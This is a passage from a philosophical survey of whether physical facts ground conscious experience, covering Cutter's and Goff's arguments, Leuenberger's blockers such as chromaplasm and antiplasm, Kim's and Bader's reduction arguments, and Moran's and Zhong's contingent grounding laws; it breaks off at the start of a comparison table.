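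### Whether we can conceive of brain states grounding experience

A physicalist might give up on a guarantee, settle for weak grounding, and accept that zombies are possible. That position would still face objections to grounding experience in the brain that do not rely on the possibility of zombies. In the clearest example, Cutter argues from the claim that we cannot conceive of an experience existing wholly in virtue of brain states, rather than the claim that we can conceive of brain states without experience.

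1. It is inconceivable that an experience should hold wholly in virtue of physical facts.
2. If this is inconceivable, it is not the case.
3. If no experience holds wholly in virtue of physical facts, physicalism is false.

It follows that physicalism is false. In Cutter's sense, to conceive of something is to form a coherent idea of a situation in which it is true. This takes more than failing to find a contradiction, but it does not require a mental picture. By "inconceivable," he means inconceivable for an ideal mind, not just for us.

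Cutter accepts Schaffer's point that we can conceive of particles without conceiving of the things they compose, but he notes that we can also conceive of the particles composing those things. For example, we can conceive of a worm wiggling wholly in virtue of its particles' movements, or of a traffic jam that consists in cars slowing down behind an accident. We cannot conceive of a traffic jam that consists in a bearded man saying "abra kadabra", although we can conceive of his *causing* one. Cutter thinks we also cannot conceive of a lump of matter having a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of being spherical.

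He argues that the brain can no more constitute an experience of pink than the lump can. If a spherical shape can't constitute the experience, other spatial arrangements can't either. It doesn't seem to help if the arrangement changes over time, if earlier stages cause later ones, or if each part occupies a position in some abstract mathematical space. But a physical description contains only facts of these kinds, so it is inconceivable that any physical facts could constitute the experience. The atoms in your brain are colorless and feel nothing, and describing their movements in more detail doesn't seem to explain the experience of pink.

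To support the second premise, Cutter proposes that if one fact grounds another and we can conceive of both together, we can conceive of the first grounding the second. He knows of no plausible exceptions outside consciousness. Schaffer's examples are not exceptions, because they show only that some impossible things are conceivable, and an exception would have to be a true grounding claim that we cannot conceive of.

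Neither premise of Cutter's argument is about necessity. Cutter finds it highly plausible that grounds necessitate what they ground, but he points out that someone can accept the argument while denying this or taking no side. A physicalist who believes in weak grounding still holds that Ann's brain state fully accounts for her pain, which is the claim Cutter finds inconceivable.

The physicalist could answer that she *can* conceive of this, by imagining a brain state, an experience and a grounding law that links them. Cutter would probably say that we could conceive of the spherical lump experiencing pink in the same way. The physicalist does better to question the second premise, using Levin's account of how we think about experience. If our concepts of experience have no links to physical concepts, we should expect not to be able to conceive of brain states grounding experiences, whether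 or not they do. Cutter replies that there is presumably also a psychological explanation of why we can't conceive of something that is red and green all over, and we still rightly conclude that nothing is. But we have no evidence that anything is red and green all over, whereas the causal argument gives us some reason to think that experiences are physical. The physicalist can therefore accept that inconceivability is evidence against her view and hold that other evidence outweighs it. Cutter does not claim to be certain of his first premise either, and says that it calls for "a good dose of epistemic humility."

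### What experience reveals about itself

Goff argues from our knowledge of what experiences are. Some concepts are transparent, meaning that having the concept puts you in a position to know the nature of the thing. Anyone with the concept of a sphere can work out, with enough thought, that a sphere is something whose surface is everywhere the same distance from its center. The concept of water is not transparent, because people had it long before they knew about H2O. Goff thinks our concepts of experiences are transparent, so that when you think about your pain in terms of how it feels, you are in a position to know what it is to be in pain.

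Goff combines this with Fine's idea, which Dasgupta also defends, that the nature of the grounded thing explains why its grounds are enough for it. For example, it is part of the nature of a party that there is one whenever people are revelling. So if Rod, Jane and Freddy are revelling, there is a party.

1. If physical facts ground pain, the nature of pain includes a condition that is enough for pain and that the physical facts logically entail.
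2. If our concept of pain is transparent, we could discover any such condition by reflection.
3. Our concept of pain is transparent.
4. Reflection reveals no such condition.

Therefore physical facts do not ground pain. The best-known candidate for the condition in step 4 is a causal role, such as being caused by injury and making people cry out. But if experiences were by definition states with certain causal roles, Mary could have worked out in her black-and-white room what it is like to see red. Goff thinks the case is clearer still in Martine Nida-Rümelin's version, where a woman with Mary's education leaves the room and sees a patch of red paint instead of a tomato. She knows exactly what her experience is like, but she can't tell which of the color experiences in her textbooks it is.

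Goff also uses this argument against Russellian monists, who say that physics leaves out the intrinsic nature of matter, and that this nature may explain consciousness. He answers that it makes no difference what else we add to matter, because the problem lies in the nature of pain, which does not point to anything of the right sort.

The first step of this argument assumes strong grounding, though the argument does not rely on the possibility of zombies. If the physical facts logically entail a condition that is by nature enough for pain, they necessitate pain, so a believer in weak grounding would reject this step as it stands. It would hardly help her to say instead that the nature of pain involves brain states that give rise to it when nothing interferes, because reflection on pain does not reveal that its nature involves brain states at all.

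Physicalists who identify experiences with brain states usually reject step 3. Papineau, for example, thinks our concepts of experience refer to brain states without revealing anything about their nature. A nonreductive physicalist can say this too, but if pain has a hidden nature, it is harder to explain why that nature isn't physical or functional. Her best reply is probably to reject step 1, as Moran does, and say that laws rather than natures connect brain states with pains. Then it doesn't matter that pain points to nothing outside itself. Goff objects that if we need unexplained laws to get from the physical to the mental, the mental no longer seems to be nothing over and above the physical. This is a serious worry, but it concerns whether the view counts as physicalism, not whether brain states ground pains.

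### Molecules and pains

Aleksiev (2021), in *Explanatory Gaps against Physicalism and Panpsychism*, returns to Schaffer's claim that gaps are everywhere. He suggests that Schaffer and his opponents mean different things when they say that there is a water molecule. Schaffer means that a complete inventory of reality would list the molecule in addition to its atoms, and we can't deduce the existence of a further item from the atoms alone. For Chalmers and Goff, talk about the molecule is another way of describing its atoms, just as talk about a party is a way of describing its guests. In this sense, we can deduce the molecule from the atoms. If Chalmers and Goff are right, we can in principle deduce all the ordinary physical facts, and the gap between brain and experience is an exception.

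Aleksiev thinks this widespread absence of gaps supports the general principle that true cases of grounding have no such gaps. Since there is a gap between brain states and experiences, the principle implies that brain states do not ground experiences. He uses the principle to defend the step from a gap to the possibility of zombies, but it counts against grounding physicalism even without that step. He also argues that consciousness would remain especially puzzling even if Schaffer were right about molecules. On his definitions, physical things have an essentially mathematical structure, whereas the essence of an experience is a feel that no description of structure captures. A law about brains and pains would therefore have to connect a structure with a feel, rather than with another structure as a law about atoms and molecules would.

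The physicalist's best reply is that the principle generalizes from the wrong cases. When we deduce facts about molecules from facts about atoms, we use physical concepts throughout, so it isn't surprising that the deduction works. Its success tells us little about what to expect when one of the concepts comes from introspection. The physicalist can add that this difference in concepts would make the connection opaque even if the grounding were strong. A physicalist who believes in weak grounding has to reject the principle in any case. On her view, the brain state does not guarantee the pain, so she should not expect even a perfect reasoner to deduce the pain from the brain state.

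## Weak grounding when something blocks consciousness

On one form of weak grounding, a brain state fully accounts for an experience in our world but occurs without it in worlds where a blocker interferes. Hawthorne introduced the idea of blockers in *Blocking Definitions of Materialism* (2002). Philosophers had long considered worlds physically like ours but with ghosts added, and a nonphysical addition could also take experiences away. *A note on the definition of physicalism* gives the example of a benevolent angel who casts a spell that stops anybody from feeling pain but leaves everything physical unchanged. Hawthorne thinks physicalists cannot allow that such blockers are possible. Leuenberger thinks physicalists can allow this, and that blockers show that a full ground need not guarantee what it grounds.

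### Chromaplasm

Let Φ be all the physical facts about our world, including the position and velocity of every particle and the value of every field at every point. Unlike P in the zombie argument, Φ does not include the claim "and that is all". Let Red be the fact that Ann is experiencing red. Leuenberger argues against Entailment as follows.

1. Possibly, physicalism is true and Red obtains as a nonfundamental fact.
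2. Necessarily, no physical facts necessitate Red.
3. Necessarily, if physicalism is true, then for every nonfundamental fact there are physical facts that fully ground it.

In a world of the kind premise 1 describes, some physical facts fully ground Red (premise 3) but do not necessitate it (premise 2). Since Entailment is supposed to hold necessarily, one possible exception refutes it, even if physicalism is false in our world. A dualist who thinks physicalism could not have been true will reject premise 1, but Leuenberger replies that a theory of grounding should not settle whether physicalism is true.

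Leuenberger's evidence for premise 2 is that we can conceive of all the physical facts obtaining without Red, and that we have no particular reason to think this apparent possibility is misleading. An obvious objection is that premises 1 and 2 cannot both be true, because physicalism is false if zombies are possible. He answers that "zombie world" has two senses. It can mean any physical duplicate of our world that lacks some of our experiences, or only such a duplicate that also contains nothing over and above the physical. Zombies in a world with nothing added can be called bare zombies, and those who lack experience because of an addition can be called blocked zombies. Premise 2 requires only that blocked zombies be possible.

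To show that physicalism can allow them, Leuenberger adapts the story about God. Suppose that God had put all the physical facts in place by the end of the seventh day, that this was enough for Ann to see red, and that He then stopped. In another world, He also added chromaplasm to the region of Ann's brain on the eighth day. Chromaplasm is a fundamental nonphysical property that makes visual experience disappear, so Ann has no experience of red there, although every physical fact is the same. Leuenberger thinks that what God could have done on the eighth day doesn't affect whether our world, where He stopped after the seventh, is purely physical. All the fundamental facts of our world are physical, so physicalism is true of it, and physical facts ground Red.

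The story makes it plausible that blockers are compatible with physicalism, but not every physicalist has reason to believe they are possible. A type-B physicalist already holds that conceivability misleads us about consciousness, so it is unclear why she should trust it about chromaplasm. A type-A physicalist thinks that once the brain is doing everything it does, there is no further fact about experience for chromaplasm to prevent. Leuenberger's evidence for premise 2 will appeal mainly to physicalists who trust conceivability and think that only blocked zombies are conceivable.

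### The glass and the fifth force

Leuenberger has a second counterexample, which does not involve consciousness. Categoricalists hold that an object's dispositions are grounded in its categorical (non-dispositional) features. On this view, a glass is fragile because of how its molecules are arranged, perhaps together with the laws of nature. Imagine a world with all our laws and a fifth fundamental force, which comes from a property that nothing in our world has. The glass has the same molecules in the same arrangement, but the extra force holds it together so well that it would not break if struck. The facts that ground the glass's fragility in our world also obtain in that world, but the glass is not fragile there.

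One might reply that the glass is still fragile but that the fifth force masks its fragility, as bubble wrap would. Leuenberger responds with the example of a desk, whose atomic nuclei would fly apart without the strong nuclear force. By the same reasoning, the desk would be disposed to disintegrate at a touch and the strong force would mask this disposition, which is absurd. A mask has to be something abnormal, and the fifth force may be normal in its own world.

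The categoricalist can also add to the ground the fact that no part of the glass has the alien property. Leuenberger objects that categoricalists want the explanation to consist of facts about our world, and that a fact involving a property found only in other worlds does not seem to be one. This is debatable, since the absence of the property is surely a feature of our world. The example is also closer to the coins in Ben's pocket than to a zombie, because a fifth force would naturally count as a physical difference.

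### Antiplasm

Internality concerns only worlds where both the ground and the grounded fact obtain, so the chromaplasm case does not refute it. Leuenberger describes a third world, where the relevant region of Ann's brain contains both chromaplasm and antiplasm, a nonphysical property that cancels the effect of chromaplasm. Ann sees red again, but Φ alone does not seem to ground Red, because explaining why she sees red requires mentioning the antiplasm. So Φ and Red both obtain in this world and in ours, but Φ grounds Red only in ours.

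This depends on counting antiplasm as part of the ground and not as a condition that lets Φ ground consciousness. Leuenberger has a principled reason to count antiplasm but not the absence of chromaplasm in our world. The presence of antiplasm is a fundamental fact, while he doubts that facts about what is absent are indispensable to grounding. Someone who rejects that distinction could give up Entailment and keep Internality.

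### What Leuenberger keeps in place of necessitation

If grounds need not necessitate what they ground, a critic may wonder whether grounding has anything to do with necessity. Leuenberger proposes constraints that are weaker than necessitation and allow for blockers.

**Supervenience of Grounding:** if exactly the same facts obtain in two worlds, the same facts ground the same facts in both.

The idea is that God did not have to add the grounding connections after creating all the facts. The principle would be trivial if "Φ grounds Red" expressed a fact, because worlds that differed in their grounding would then also differ in their facts. Leuenberger does not count grounding claims as stating facts, and anyone who does can restrict the principle to facts that are not about grounding.

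**Supervenience on Fundamentals:** if two worlds have the same fundamental facts, they have all the same facts.

The chromaplasm world satisfies this constraint because it has a fundamental fact that ours lacks. The constraint rules out a world where Ann sees green but the fundamental facts are exactly the same as ours. Weak grounding based on contingent laws allows worlds to differ in experience without differing in anything more basic, so the constraint seems to rule it out too, unless the laws count as fundamental facts.

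Leuenberger thinks this constraint is too strong in one respect. Perhaps there could be worlds with no fundamental facts, where every fact has a ground, that ground has a further ground, and so on forever. The constraint would imply that any two such worlds are exactly alike, since neither has any fundamental facts. His final version, Supervenience on Grounds, starts by tracing each fact in either world down through its grounds. If every such path ends in a fundamental fact that the other world shares, or eventually includes only facts that obtain in both worlds, then the two worlds have all the same facts. This principle follows from Entailment but does not imply it.

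If our world does have a fundamental level, Supervenience on Fundamentals has an important consequence for zombies.

1. If physicalism is true, all the fundamental facts of our world are physical.
2. A minimal physical duplicate of our world has the same fundamental facts and no others.
3. So, by Supervenience on Fundamentals, it has all the same facts as our world, including Red.

Bare zombies are therefore impossible if physicalism is true. Leuenberger rejects Entailment but keeps □(P → Q). Assuming physicalism, his view allows the following worlds.

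| World | Nonphysical additions to Φ | Does Ann see red? | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | None | Yes, because of Φ | Yes |
| Chromaplasm world | Chromaplasm | No | Yes |
| Antiplasm world | Chromaplasm and antiplasm | Yes, but not because of Φ alone | Yes |
| Bare zombie world | None | No | No |

This fits the view that Leuenberger defended in 2008 under the name "ceteris absentibus physicalism", from the Latin for "other things being absent". On this view, the physical facts are enough for experience as long as nothing else is there to interfere.

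### Can anything block an experience?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk objects to blockers because he thinks a physical state guarantees any conscious state that it is identical with or constitutes. Nonreductive physicalists need to answer only the claim about constitution, which does not always provide a guarantee. A block of marble can constitute a statue, but a block of the same shape formed by erosion might not be a statue. Kirk could correctly reply that the marble's history makes the difference and that Φ includes this history, but that does not show that constitution must still hold when something *nonphysical* is added. His own view would show this, because if statements about experience only redescribe the physical facts, there is nothing separate to block. A physicalist who relies on grounding because she rejects that view can resist the objection.

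The necessitarian can instead reply that the absence of blockers is part of the full ground. The usual definition of a blocker lends support to this reply. According to *On the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, a thesis that discusses Leuenberger's 2008 paper, an item b blocks a mental property m relative to a physical property p when p without b necessitates m, and p with b necessitates the absence of m. (The definition needs loosening to allow for antiplasm.) So anyone who accepts a blocker already accepts that the physical property and the absence of the blocker together necessitate the experience. Let T be the fact that there are no fundamental facts beyond those in Φ. The necessitarian can say that Φ and T together ground and necessitate Red.

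Leuenberger replies with a dilemma. Facts may be sparse, meaning natural and relatively fundamental, or merely abundant, like the disjunctive facts we can construct at will.

- Suppose T is sparse. If Φ grounded T, then Φ would ground Red without help, since Φ and T together ground Red. The necessitarian denies that Φ alone grounds Red, so she must say that Φ does not ground T. Our world then contains a sparse fact that is neither physical nor grounded in the physical, and physicalism is false.
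- Suppose T is merely abundant. Then it cannot be indispensable in grounding anything, because whatever has a ground at all has one that consists only of sparse facts.

Neither half of the dilemma is decisive. A physicalist might reasonably say that T threatens her view only if it is about the presence of something nonphysical, and T is about an absence. If Leuenberger regards T as sparse, he has to say that Φ grounds T without necessitating it, since T is false in the chromaplasm world. The necessitarian will find this no easier to accept than the same claim about Red. If he regards T as merely abundant, he relies on a principle about abundant facts that the necessitarian has no obvious reason to accept.

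The two sides can agree about which worlds are possible. Both can accept the chromaplasm world and say that Ann sees red only because nothing interferes. As with the coins, they disagree about whether the lack of interference is part of the ground or a background condition. So a physicalist can accept blocked zombies and keep strong grounding, as long as she includes T in the ground.

*A note on the definition of physicalism* goes further and argues that physicalism excludes blockers. It starts from Frank Jackson's account of a minimal physical duplicate of our world, which contains only what it must to be physically like ours. If the angel is possible, a world could be physically like ours but contain no pain. The pains in our world would then be more than it must contain, so our world would not be a minimal physical duplicate of itself. The paper concludes that our world would contain something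 nonphysical. But this last step assumes that anything the physical facts do not guarantee is nonphysical, which believers in weak grounding deny.

Leuenberger measures minimality differently. For him, one world is less than or equal to another if all its fundamental facts also hold in the other. The angel's world has all our fundamental facts and one more, so ours is smaller. The paper objects that this fails to order worlds properly, because if experiences are not fundamental, our world and one with inverted colors (where people see red when we see green) could have the same fundamental facts. Each would then be less than or equal to the other even though they differ. Leuenberger can answer that distinct worlds always differ in some fundamental fact, so an inverted world must contain an addition that changes people's experiences. This is consistent, but it assumes Supervenience on Fundamentals,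 which a dualist will want a reason to believe.

*Physicalism UnBlocked* (2020) argues that blockers pose no distinct problem for defining physicalism in terms of supervenience, and that any problem they do pose is an elaborate version of a familiar objection to such definitions. This may be right without affecting Leuenberger's argument against Entailment, which requires only that blockers be possible and compatible with physicalism.

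### Which zombies a blocker explains

The words "and that is all" protect the zombie argument from the possibility of ghosts. As Chalmers explains, choosing a positive truth for Q, such as that Ann sees red, would also protect it, since adding a ghost would not make that false. If blockers are possible, a positive truth is not enough, because adding chromaplasm would make it false that Ann sees red. Leuenberger therefore has a good answer to anyone who argues from the mere possibility of Φ without Red to the falsity of physicalism, because they have overlooked worlds with blockers.

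Leuenberger cannot give the same answer when the argument includes "and that is all", because a world with a blocked zombie contains something besides P. His constraint rules out bare zombies, so he must accept the third premise of this version, that their possibility would refute physicalism. He therefore has to reject one of the other premises. In 2008 he challenged the first, suggesting that we may be unable to conceive of bare zombies and that when we try, we conceive only of a world where something blocks experience.

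That challenge concerns positive conceivability, which requires imagining a situation and not just failing to find a contradiction. Leuenberger says that whatever we leave out of an imagined scene remains unspecified, so someone who imagines nothing has not imagined that there is nothing. We can imagine a table with no apples on it because we are familiar with apples, but we cannot picture the absence of a property wholly unlike any we know. He thinks that adding the caption "and nothing else exists" does not help, because captions are unreliable. One can picture Thomas Hobbes drawing figures and add the caption "Hobbes squares the circle", even though squaring the circle is impossible.

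Chalmers replied that absences are positively conceivable, and that the absence of unfamiliar things is no different in principle. *On the Hard Problem of Consciousness* supports him by suggesting that we let one symbol stand for every further fundamental thing, familiar or not, and imagine crossing it out. The paper would also allow only one caption, "and that is all", on the grounds that it could not contradict itself and that our own world shows that its structure can exist with nothing added. But if our world has nothing added, it also contains consciousness, so it does not show that the caption is consistent with a world of zombies. The symbol suggestion is more convincing, because we seem to understand "nothing else exists" without a list of everything it excludes.

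Even if Leuenberger is right about imagination, Chalmers can run his argument with negative conceivability, which requires only that nobody could rule out bare zombies a priori. Knowing that no blocker interferes with Ann's brain does not seem to bring us closer to deducing that she sees red. Leuenberger's physicalist could deny that negative conceivability implies possibility, but this is the type-B reply, which believers in strong grounding can also give.

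## Whether strong grounding leads back to reduction

A physicalist who allows blockers gives up necessitation to answer the zombie argument. Nonreductive physicalists have a separate reason to give it up. Jaegwon Kim argued that if physical properties fix mental properties in every possible world, then mental properties are themselves physical. Strong grounding seems to imply that physical properties do fix mental properties in this way, so it may lead nonreductive physicalists back to the reduction they were trying to avoid.

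### Kim's argument

Kim's argument starts from strong supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on supervenience distinguishes this from weak supervenience, which compares individuals only within a single world. If the mental weakly supervenes on the physical, Ann cannot have a zombie twin in her own world but could have one in another, whereas strong supervenience rules out a zombie twin in any world.

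Call the physical properties that a subject has, taken together, her physical nature. Strong supervenience then implies that whoever is in pain, in any world, has a physical nature that guarantees pain in anyone who has it. Writing ∀ for "every", ∃ for "some" and N for a physical nature:

□∀x(Pain x → ∃N(Nx ∧ □∀y(Ny → Pain y)))

The grounding physicalism of Kroedel and Schulz implies this, and Kim's argument allows for multiple realizability just as their view does.

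Suppose only three physical natures, C, O and S, can produce pain. Humans have C when their C-fibres are stimulated, injured octopuses have O, and damaged silicon creatures have S. Let D be the property of having C, O or S.

1. In every possible world, whoever has C is in pain, and the same goes for O and S. So whoever has D is in pain.
2. In every possible world, whoever is in pain has C, O or S. So whoever is in pain has D.
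3. Pain and D are therefore necessarily coextensive, meaning that in every world exactly the same individuals have them.
4. Necessarily coextensive properties are identical.
5. D is a physical property, because it is a disjunction of physical properties.

Pain is therefore a physical property. A creature with both C-fibres and silicon circuits is no exception, since it satisfies two of D's disjuncts and is in pain. D would actually be infinitely long, because Ann's physical nature changes whenever she grows a new hair, but this does not affect the argument.

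Kim's own proof counted the physical properties a subject lacks as part of her nature. This requires the negation of a physical property to be physical, which is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we don't credit cats with a geological property just for not being igneous, sedimentary or metamorphic. Bader, in *The grounding argument against non-reductive moral realism*, notes that James van Cleve repaired the proof by using only the properties that a subject has.

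The conclusion contradicts nonreductive physicalism, and step 3 may already do so. According to Francescotti (1998), nonreductive physicalists deny both that mental properties are identical with physical ones and that any lawlike "if and only if" statement links the two.

### Whether the disjunction is a physical property

One reply is that there is no such property as D. If a property is whatever a predicate stands for, then "has C or O or S" stands for one. But if properties are universals, as David Armstrong thought, there may be no disjunctive ones. A human, an octopus and a silicon creature may have nothing physical in common except that each has C, O or S.

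Bader answers in *Grounding, reduction, and analysis* that a disjunctive property is one that can have more than one full ground. C, O and S can each fully ground pain, so pain is disjunctive in this sense, and anyone who denies that disjunctive properties exist must also deny that the property of pain exists. Bader allows that some disjunctive properties are more than lists. The shades of red, for example, have something in common. But a nonreductive physicalist who says that pain is unified and D is not must say what unifies pain. If it is a physical or functional feature, then D has that feature too. If it is the way pain feels, she relies on a difference between pain and D that Bader thinks nothing in their grounds could explain.

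Another reply accepts that D is a property but denies that it is physical. Combining properties of one kind does not always produce another of that kind. For instance, scarlet and crimson are each a specific shade, but being either scarlet or crimson is not. Similarly, D might not be one of the properties that the physical sciences study, in which case Francescotti's nonreductive physicalist can accept step 3.

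Bader has another reason to think that pain is not a neurological property. Ann is in pain, but her C-fibres are not, so the property we identify with pain has to belong to Ann. The best candidate is the property of having firing C-fibres. If that were neurological, any object with neurons among its parts would have neurological properties, however arbitrarily we picked it out.

None of this shows that pain is anything more than physical, because D is built from physical properties using only "and" and "or". Bader calls this sort of irreducibility shallow. It may satisfy a physicalist who wants only to deny that pain belongs to neuroscience, but not one who thinks pain differs in kind from anything we could construct out of physical properties.

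### Pains without physical grounds

A physicalist who thinks physicalism could have been false can reject step 2. If there is a world where a ghost is in pain without having C, O or S, then pain is not necessarily coextensive with D. She can say this without giving up Entailment.

Kroedel and Schulz suggest that they could make their physicalism contingent by restricting it to mental properties that someone actually has. But people actually have pain, so the restricted view still implies that every possible pain has a physical ground, which is all that step 2 needs.

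The physicalist has to allow that ghosts could be in pain specifically, and Bader sees two difficulties with this. If nothing grounds the ghost's state, then the state is fundamental. Bader thinks that a property cannot be fundamental in one world and have grounds in another, so the ghost does not have Ann's property but an alien one that plays a similar role. If instead some ectoplasmic state E grounds the ghost's pain, then pain is coextensive with having C or O or S or E. This property is non-physical only because of E. Ann's pain does not depend on E, so a reductive physicalist could accept that pain is irreducible in this sense.

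The claim about fundamentality is easier to resist. If the ghost feels exactly what Ann feels, it is natural to say that the ghost is in pain, whatever pain's basis is in other worlds. The difficulty with E is more serious. The ghost reply was supposed to defend the view that human pain is distinct from everything physical, but it shows only that the word "pain" also covers some nonphysical cases.

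### Bader's version

The most common objection to Kim is that necessarily coextensive properties can be distinct. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, but being trilateral does not seem to be the same property as being triangular. Bader accepts this objection but argues that physicalists who rely on grounding face a stronger version of Kim's argument.

He looks for a standard of identity that distinguishes properties more finely than coextension does, but that doesn't count every description as a new property. Being round and red, for example, is the same property as being red and round. His proposal is that two nonfundamental properties are identical if and only if they have the same possible grounds and those grounds give rise to them in the same way. Being trilateral and being triangular then come out as distinct, since a figure has one because of its sides and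 the other because of its angles. (Bader allows elsewhere that sides and angles may ultimately have the same underlying grounds.)

Bader first used this proposal against philosophers who think that moral properties are not natural properties. Applied to pain, the argument runs as follows.

1. In every possible case of pain, physical properties fully ground it.
2. A disjunction or conjunction of physical properties is itself a physical property.
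3. Any of its disjuncts can ground a disjunctive property, and its conjuncts together ground a conjunctive one.
4. So there is a physical property with the same possible grounds as pain.
5. Properties with the same possible grounds are identical, provided that the grounds give rise to them in the same way.

Suppose that C consists of two properties, having stimulated C-fibres (F) and having a brain in working order (W). In humans, F and W together ground pain. The physical counterpart of pain is then the property (F and W) or O or S. A subject can have this property because she has F and W, because she has O, or because she has S, and these are also the ways in which she can be in pain. If pain and this property are grounded in the same way, they are one property.

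Pain is identical with the disjunction, so C grounds both. Pain is not identical with its grounds, since nothing grounds itself. Kroedel and Schulz conceded that a pain might be identical with some physical event other than the one that grounds it, and Bader's construction provides a candidate for that event.

A physicalist might answer that pain hurts and the disjunction doesn't, so they cannot be identical. Bader replies that this assumes what it is meant to prove. A nonfundamental property must get all its features from its grounds, so nothing could make two properties with all the same grounds differ. He compares this physicalist to philosophers who say that a statue and its clay are distinct and then struggle to explain how two things made of the same parts could have different features.

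The qualification in step 5 leaves more room to avoid reduction. In ethics, Bader suggests that descriptive properties ground goodness through normative grounding, a special relation governed by the laws of ethics. On his view, they ground the corresponding disjunctive property through ordinary metaphysical grounding, which needs no laws. Because the two properties have the same grounds in different ways, they can be distinct, even if the laws of ethics hold in every possible world.

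This suggests that a physicalist can answer the argument without giving up necessitation. Schaffer's necessary grounding laws link C with pain, while C grounds the disjunction just because of what "or" means. Bader acknowledges that if grounding always needs such laws, as Schaffer thinks, no property is reducible. He takes this as a reason to doubt that grounding always needs them, but a physicalist could say that only some grounding does. Kim's original argument would still apply to this physicalist if necessarily coextensive properties were always identical, but few nonreductive physicalists need to accept that.

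### Contingent grounding laws

Moran's (2021) Oxford seminar talk, *On why grounding physicalists need contingent grounding laws*, draws a more radical conclusion, and its abstract proposes contingent metaphysical laws. Physicalists usually think they can ignore Kim's argument because they need not accept strong supervenience. Moran replies that they face pressure to accept it, including from widely held principles about grounding. For example, Kit Fine suggests that it may be in the nature of each mental property to have some physical ground. If he is right, no possible pain lacks a physical ground, and together with Entailment this implies strong supervenience.

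Moran agrees with Bader that a finer standard of identity does not solve the problem, and concludes that nonreductive physicalists have to reject strong supervenience. Moran considers but rejects a special grounding relation for the mind, like Bader's normative grounding. On Moran's view, physical properties ground mental properties in the ordinary metaphysical sense, according to laws that could have been different. Other grounding laws hold in every world, so grounding is sometimes strong and sometimes weak.

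Suppose that under our grounding laws, C, O and S each ground pain. In a world without the law for S, a damaged silicon creature has S and feels nothing. In another world, C might ground a tickle. Pain and the disjunction D are coextensive in every world with our grounding laws, but not in every possible world, so step 1 of Kim's argument fails. Bader's construction fails too, because in some worlds C grounds D but not pain.

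Moran says that denying that grounds necessitate is not enough, and blockers may help to explain why. If C grounds pain except when chromaplasm is present, we can replace C in the disjunction with "C and no chromaplasm". If we do the same for O and S, the disjunction is again coextensive with pain, except in cases where a further nonphysical item such as antiplasm restores the pain. A physicalist could reasonably hold that adding the absence of chromaplasm does not make the disjunction nonphysical. With contingent laws, the only comparable repair is to add the laws themselves, as in "C, in a world where C grounds pain". Bader notes that a property that includes the laws in this way will ordinarily no longer belong to its original family. Here, it would no longer be straightforwardly physical.

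Bader doubts a similar defense in ethics. He argues that if moral properties are different in kind from descriptive ones, this should be because of what they are, not because the moral laws happen to vary between worlds. The same worry applies to pain. If brains and pains are as different as Moran thinks, they should be just as different even if the grounding laws turned out to be necessary. The contingency of the laws would prove that pain is not D without explaining why.

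Another of Bader's objections has less force in the case of consciousness. If moral laws were contingent, he says, we could not find out which ones hold, because we cannot observe goodness and look for patterns in where it occurs. But we can observe our own pains and correlate them with events in our brains, though we still have to assume that other people's brains work the same way.

### Zhong's argument from causation

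Zhong (2021), in *Physicalism without supervenience*, gives up strong supervenience for a different reason. Philosophers commonly conflate the claim that the mental depends on the physical with the claim that the physical determines the mental. Zhong separates them by comparing the dependence of mind on matter with causal dependence, which does not require necessitation because the causal laws could have been different. The laws that link physical facts with the facts that depend on them, which Zhong calls ontological laws, could have been different too. So the mental can depend on the physical even if the physical does not guarantee it.

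Some philosophers think a property's nature consists in what it disposes things to do, so they deny that causal laws are contingent. Zhong answers that this view is highly controversial and that phenomenal properties, for example, do not seem to fit it. Even if causal laws were necessary, they might be probabilistic, in which case a cause would still not guarantee its effect.

The analogy shows that dependence does not always involve necessitation, but a dualist can agree, since she thinks that brain states cause experiences without guaranteeing them. To be a physicalist, Zhong needs ontological dependence to be closer than causal dependence in some other respect. Constitution is the obvious model, but Zhong doesn't think it fits, because constitution does seem to necessitate. Anything whose particles had the same configuration as those of the Venus de Milo would be a statue of Venus de Milo.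 Zhong can therefore answer Kirk's claim that whatever constitutes a conscious state guarantees it by denying that brain states constitute experiences. But this answer deprives physicalists of the most familiar example of something that is nothing over and above its physical basis.

Zhong thinks a major advantage of the view is that the possibility of zombies would no longer threaten physicalism. Moran treats this as a by-product of an argument that nonreductive physicalists should accept for other reasons. Moran's case is therefore harder to dismiss as just a way to avoid the zombie argument, provided that the necessary laws discussed above don't already solve the problem.

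### Zombies under different laws

If grounding laws are contingent, a zombie world need only lack the law that links C with pain. It need not contain chromaplasm or anything else that our world lacks. If "and that is all" does not cover the laws themselves, P is true and Q is false in that world, so the physicalist rejects □(P → Q) and therefore the third premise of Chalmers's argument. She can also allow worlds with inverted colors, where the brain state that grounds an experience of red in our world grounds an experience of green because the law is different.

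Bader defends a physicalism of this sort by comparing experiences with dispositions. If the causal laws are contingent, a glass that is fragile here might not be in a world with different laws, even with its molecules arranged in the same way. Nobody concludes from this that fragility is nonphysical. Bader says a world of zombies is no more problematic than a world with no causation, where things have shapes and structures but no dispositions. Unlike Moran, he holds that metaphysical grounding always necessitates, so he describes the relation between brain and experience as a nonmetaphysical kind of grounding. The comparison is useful, but we can explain what fragility is by describing what would happen if someone struck the glass, and there seems to be no similar account of what pain is.

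Contingent laws still rule out a zombie in the same world as its conscious duplicate. A law applies throughout its world, so if Ann has a physical duplicate in another galaxy, the duplicate is in pain whenever she is. Weak supervenience therefore still holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that someone who accepts weak supervenience and denies strong has to explain why duplicates who can differ across worlds cannot differ within one. The generality of the laws is one explanation.

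But a mixed world also seems conceivable, where Ann feels pain and her duplicate next door feels nothing. Bader says that if there is such a world, its Ann has an alien fundamental property and not the pain we know. This is hard to combine with trust in conceivability, because someone who thinks zombies are possible because she can conceive of them can just as easily conceive of a mixed world where Ann feels exactly what she feels here.

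Physical duplicates within a world might also differ in consciousness because their surroundings differ. Moran, in *Living without microphysical supervenience*, argues that microphysical facts can ground consciousness even though consciousness does not supervene on them, since whether a thing is conscious can depend on factors outside it. Such variation does not by itself make a zombie world possible, because a complete physical duplicate of our world would reproduce the surroundings too.

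Bader adds that a grounding law should connect a ground to its result without supplying content of its own, so the ground must be at least as complex as what it grounds. On this view, no possible law could make a single neuron ground a highly complex state of mind.

### How these laws differ from a dualist's

A dualist like Chalmers can agree that contingent laws link brain states to experiences. For Bader, dualism differs from physicalism in whether experiences are fundamental. Dualists typically regard them as fundamental, but an experience grounded in a brain state is not.

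| | Necessary grounding laws | Contingent grounding laws | A dualist's causal laws |
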